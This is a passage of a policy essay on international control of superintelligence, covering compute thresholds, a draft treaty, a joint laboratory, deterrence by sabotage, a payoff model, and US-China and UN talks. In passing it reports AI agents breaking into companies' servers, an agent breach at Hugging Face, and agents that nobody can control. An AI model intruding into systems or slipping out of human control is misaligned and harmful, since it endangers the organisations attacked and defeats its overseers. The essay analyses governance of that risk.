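Any fixed threshold therefore becomes more permissive every year. If a treaty banned training runs above 5×10²⁶ FLOP and never lowered the limit, in three years a developer could legally train a model that would take 27 times that much compute to train today. To hold capability constant, the limit would have to fall to about 1.9×10²⁵ FLOP after three years and 7×10²³ after six. Aguirre's agency could make these cuts, but each would bring more places under inspection, from a few giant data centres at first to universities and ordinary businesses later.

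Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of average progress, and inspectors might not hear of the next such invention until someone had used it.

Inspectors also cannot tell from a chip count what the chips are doing, since the same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to check, because tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips is still at an early stage. Counting the chips inside a country misses those its companies rent abroad. In November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions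 should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A developer can also copy capability by training a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. The compute it uses then understates what the new model can do. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use the technique, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

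Inspection is easiest while only a few factories make the best chips. American export controls may shorten that period, because they give China a reason to build its own supply chain. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, thinks Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind. If he is wrong, inspectors will have to track chips from factories they know much less about.

### Owning the most dangerous work together

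Governments could replace national AI projects with a joint one instead of inspecting them. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants proposed this for uranium in 1946. The usual model for AI is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European countries fund and run together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti (the founder of ControlAI) and Claire Dennis proposed a consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would prohibit such work everywhere else and share the benefits.

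A joint laboratory would make violations easier to recognise, because any very large training run outside it would be illegal whatever its purpose. Its staff could also spend a year studying a worrying model without fear that a rival would overtake them.

A joint international laboratory would put the most powerful AI in the world in one place, and every member would have a reason to take a copy. The 1946 consultants planned to spread atomic plants among many countries, but doing the same with AI would give thieves more chances to copy the model. If the laboratory stayed on one site, the other members would have to trust the host country not to take it over.

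Joint ownership does not solve the alignment problem either. An international team could lose control of a superintelligence as easily as a company could, although it would be under less pressure to hurry. Scher and colleagues would therefore postpone a globally monitored project until the end of a long ban, once researchers had a record of solving alignment problems.

Few governments have shown interest in international control. Hendrycks and colleagues note that policymakers have paid less attention to a "CERN for AI" than to an American project to build superintelligence first. Zaidi and Dafoe studied the Baruch Plan for nuclear weapons and concluded that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". The quotation is from their abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's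 *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023).

### A treaty against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people had signed by the end of the year. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. ControlAI is trying to persuade legislators to support such a ban. Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty that explains how a ban would work, which the statement does not.

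The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the European Union's AI Act and a hundredth of California's. Some models that anyone can already download took more compute than this to train, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another one from scratch with that much compute.

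Outside monitored sites, nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips together. At the speed in the example above, 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, so the cap could not by itself enforce the lower threshold. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, then after three years 16 chips could match the capability of a 10²⁴ FLOP run today with about 67 days of training.

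For this reason the treaty would also restrict research on making AI more capable. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Approved training runs could use only methods on an agreed list. The United States and China would at first govern the treaty through a council, which could admit other countries. Members would respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and if those failed, they could disrupt any prohibited project by other means. The ban might last decades.

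Scher and colleagues admit that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, could expose secrets to inspectors, and would give governments powers they could abuse. But they argue that the present course carries a greater risk of tyranny, because a private company that succeeded in aligning a superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it.

The research ban is the hardest part to defend. An idea for a better training method may fit on a few pages, so it is harder to control than chips, which governments can lock up. Interviews and whistleblowers might expose a company that broke the rules, but they would work much less well against a government that hid its own scientists, the kind of cheating that would worry the United States and China most. Without the research ban, though, the limits on training would gradually stop working. The ban would need intrusive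 controls on science to last for decades.

A country could also leave the agreement openly. With 100,000 of its remaining chips, it could complete the training run in the example in less than five months. The 1946 consultants had hoped for two or three years of warning before a country could turn its power reactors to bomb-making. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend the warning time for AI to a decade or more, but people would lose most of the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips as a compromise.

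They wrote in November 2025 that the treaty would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, and that it had to come before anyone trained a dangerous system. Once such a system existed, governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. A year later, AI agents were breaking into companies' servers and doing part of the research on their successors. Governments therefore probably already need some control over how people run models, and research by AI could make methods improve faster than threefold a year.

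### Threatened sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed an alternative that does not require a treaty. They argue that a country trying to build a superintelligence endangers the others because it might lose control of the system, which could harm everyone, or keep control and gain the power to dominate them. They conclude that rivals would sabotage the project before it finished. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the major powers.

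A country would start with spying and secret sabotage, like the Stuxnet operation that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It could then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Building a data centre underground would offer some protection, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that it would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars in total. Leaders have little reason to begin such a project if they know that rivals can stop it.

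Deterrence could work between governments that distrust each other too much to sign an agreement. But it requires both sides to know what will provoke an attack, and outsiders can't tell a training run that will produce superintelligence from an ordinary commercial one. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 if its rival succeeds and 20 if it attacks, including losses from the rival's retaliation. It will attack once it thinks the rival has more than a 20% chance of success. If the rival believes the threshold is 40%, it may continue at 30% and start a conflict that neither side wanted.

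Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that governments reduce this danger by announcing in advance how they would respond to each kind of project, letting rivals see more of what happens in their data centres, and building those centres far from cities. These measures would help, but they require much of the openness that makes a treaty difficult. Sabotage may also only delay a project, and the victim has good reason to hide its next attempt better.

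They reject a voluntary moratorium because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, and because no country could check that others were complying. This criticism is much weaker against the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which includes inspections and a threat of force. Countries might sabotage a secret project under either plan, but under the treaty they would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a violation, so an attack would be less likely to come from a misunderstanding.

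### Which situation governments believe they are in

Whether an agreement can last depends partly on what each government thinks it would gain by cheating. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result for the United States first, then for China. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| What the two countries do | If the builder could control the system | If nobody could control the system |
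|---|---|---|
| Both keep the limits | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the United States cheats | 5, 0 | −100, −100 |
| Only China cheats | 0, 5 | −100, −100 |
| Both cheat | 1, 1 | −100, −100 |

If the builder could control the system, the two countries would again face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and an agreement would need inspectors who will catch cheating, as well as penalties large enough to cancel the gain from it. If nobody could control the system, neither country could gain by building it. Both would want to stop, and inspections would mainly reassure each country that the other understood the danger.

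In practice governments are uncertain. Suppose both think there is a 10% chance that the system would be uncontrollable, and that the danger is the same whether one country builds it or both do. Cheating against a country that keeps the limits is then worth:

0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (−100) = −5.5

Keeping the limits is worth 3, so neither country would want to cheat if it were sure the other would comply. Cheating would be the better choice only if the chance of losing control was below about 2%. A country that feared its rival would cheat might cheat too, but with these numbers it should keep the limits if it thinks the rival is at least 10% likely to keep them too.

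That result changes if a government thinks living under a rival's superintelligence would be as bad as losing control of one. The 0 in the table then becomes −100, and the government should keep the limits only if it is at least 91% sure that its rival will too. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this attitude with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and expect it could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control.

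Governments therefore have to agree on the danger of losing control, but they also need either to believe that they could survive defeat by a rival or to have inspections good enough to make them nearly certain that the rival is not cheating. Today's chips might allow that much certainty about the largest training runs, but better training methods will reduce it every year.

American leaders mostly talk as if the system would be controllable and the winner would gain a great deal. Trump talks of winning AI, for example, and Bessent calls America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Amodei wants a global slowdown, but he also wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government feared superintelligence enough to agree to stop.

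### What the United States and China have agreed

Amodei's September essay angered Beijing by calling for both cooperation with China and continued restrictions on chip sales to the country. China's foreign ministry replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. Global Times, a state newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing would ask what cooperation on safety looks like if the United States also limits China's access to computing power, the Los Angeles Times reports.

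Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND warned in 2025 against plans that lock in one country's lead, which affects how negotiators should write the limits. Freezing each country's number of chips would preserve the American lead in compute. Limiting the size of each training run would treat the United States and China more equally, because China has enough chips to reach the same ceiling, though the United States could still run many more copies of its existing models.

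The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

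The channel would be useful only if each government learned about incidents in its own country. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents, then agree which ones to pass on. He thinks they would probably use the channel if an agent broke into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, OpenAI would not have had to report the Hugging Face breach through the channel, even though the breach was the clearest warning of the year.

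In November Bessent added that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that they had set the next session for 27 November. It is unclear whether the session took place.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, they agreed that AI should never take major military action by itself. The agreement goes further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Biden said that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It covers the military use of AI and does not limit how capable the systems can become. Bessent did not explain how either country would check that the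 other was complying. Checking would be hard, because a country could formally comply by having a person approve every recommendation a machine makes.

Xi also asked for closer coordination on the safety risks of AI, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). But three days before the meeting, the United States had introduced its new restrictions on renting chips abroad. China threatened countermeasures, and the summit ended without a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

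Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He says China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes it reluctant to accept limits. He still expects the talks to help both governments understand the risks, and they may need that understanding before they can negotiate anything stronger. Evidence that one country's researchers could not control their own systems might change the payoff the other country expects from racing.

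### The United Nations

China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess evidence about AI. It also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a regular meeting of governments. Neither body has the power to inspect data centres or limit training runs.

Trump opposes giving an international body such powers. In Shenzhen he told other leaders that the United States would resist "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" the day before. After the meeting with Xi, Fox News reported that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. Trump's two statements are compatible if he would accept rules he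 negotiated with Xi but not rules imposed by an international body.

The Security Council can order countries to comply with its decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them. Both governments would therefore have to consent to a binding limit on superintelligence before other countries could help to enforce it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came about in a similar way. In August 1967, after years of disagreement, the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament conference in Geneva. Other countries won changes to the text before the General Assembly endorsed it the following June.
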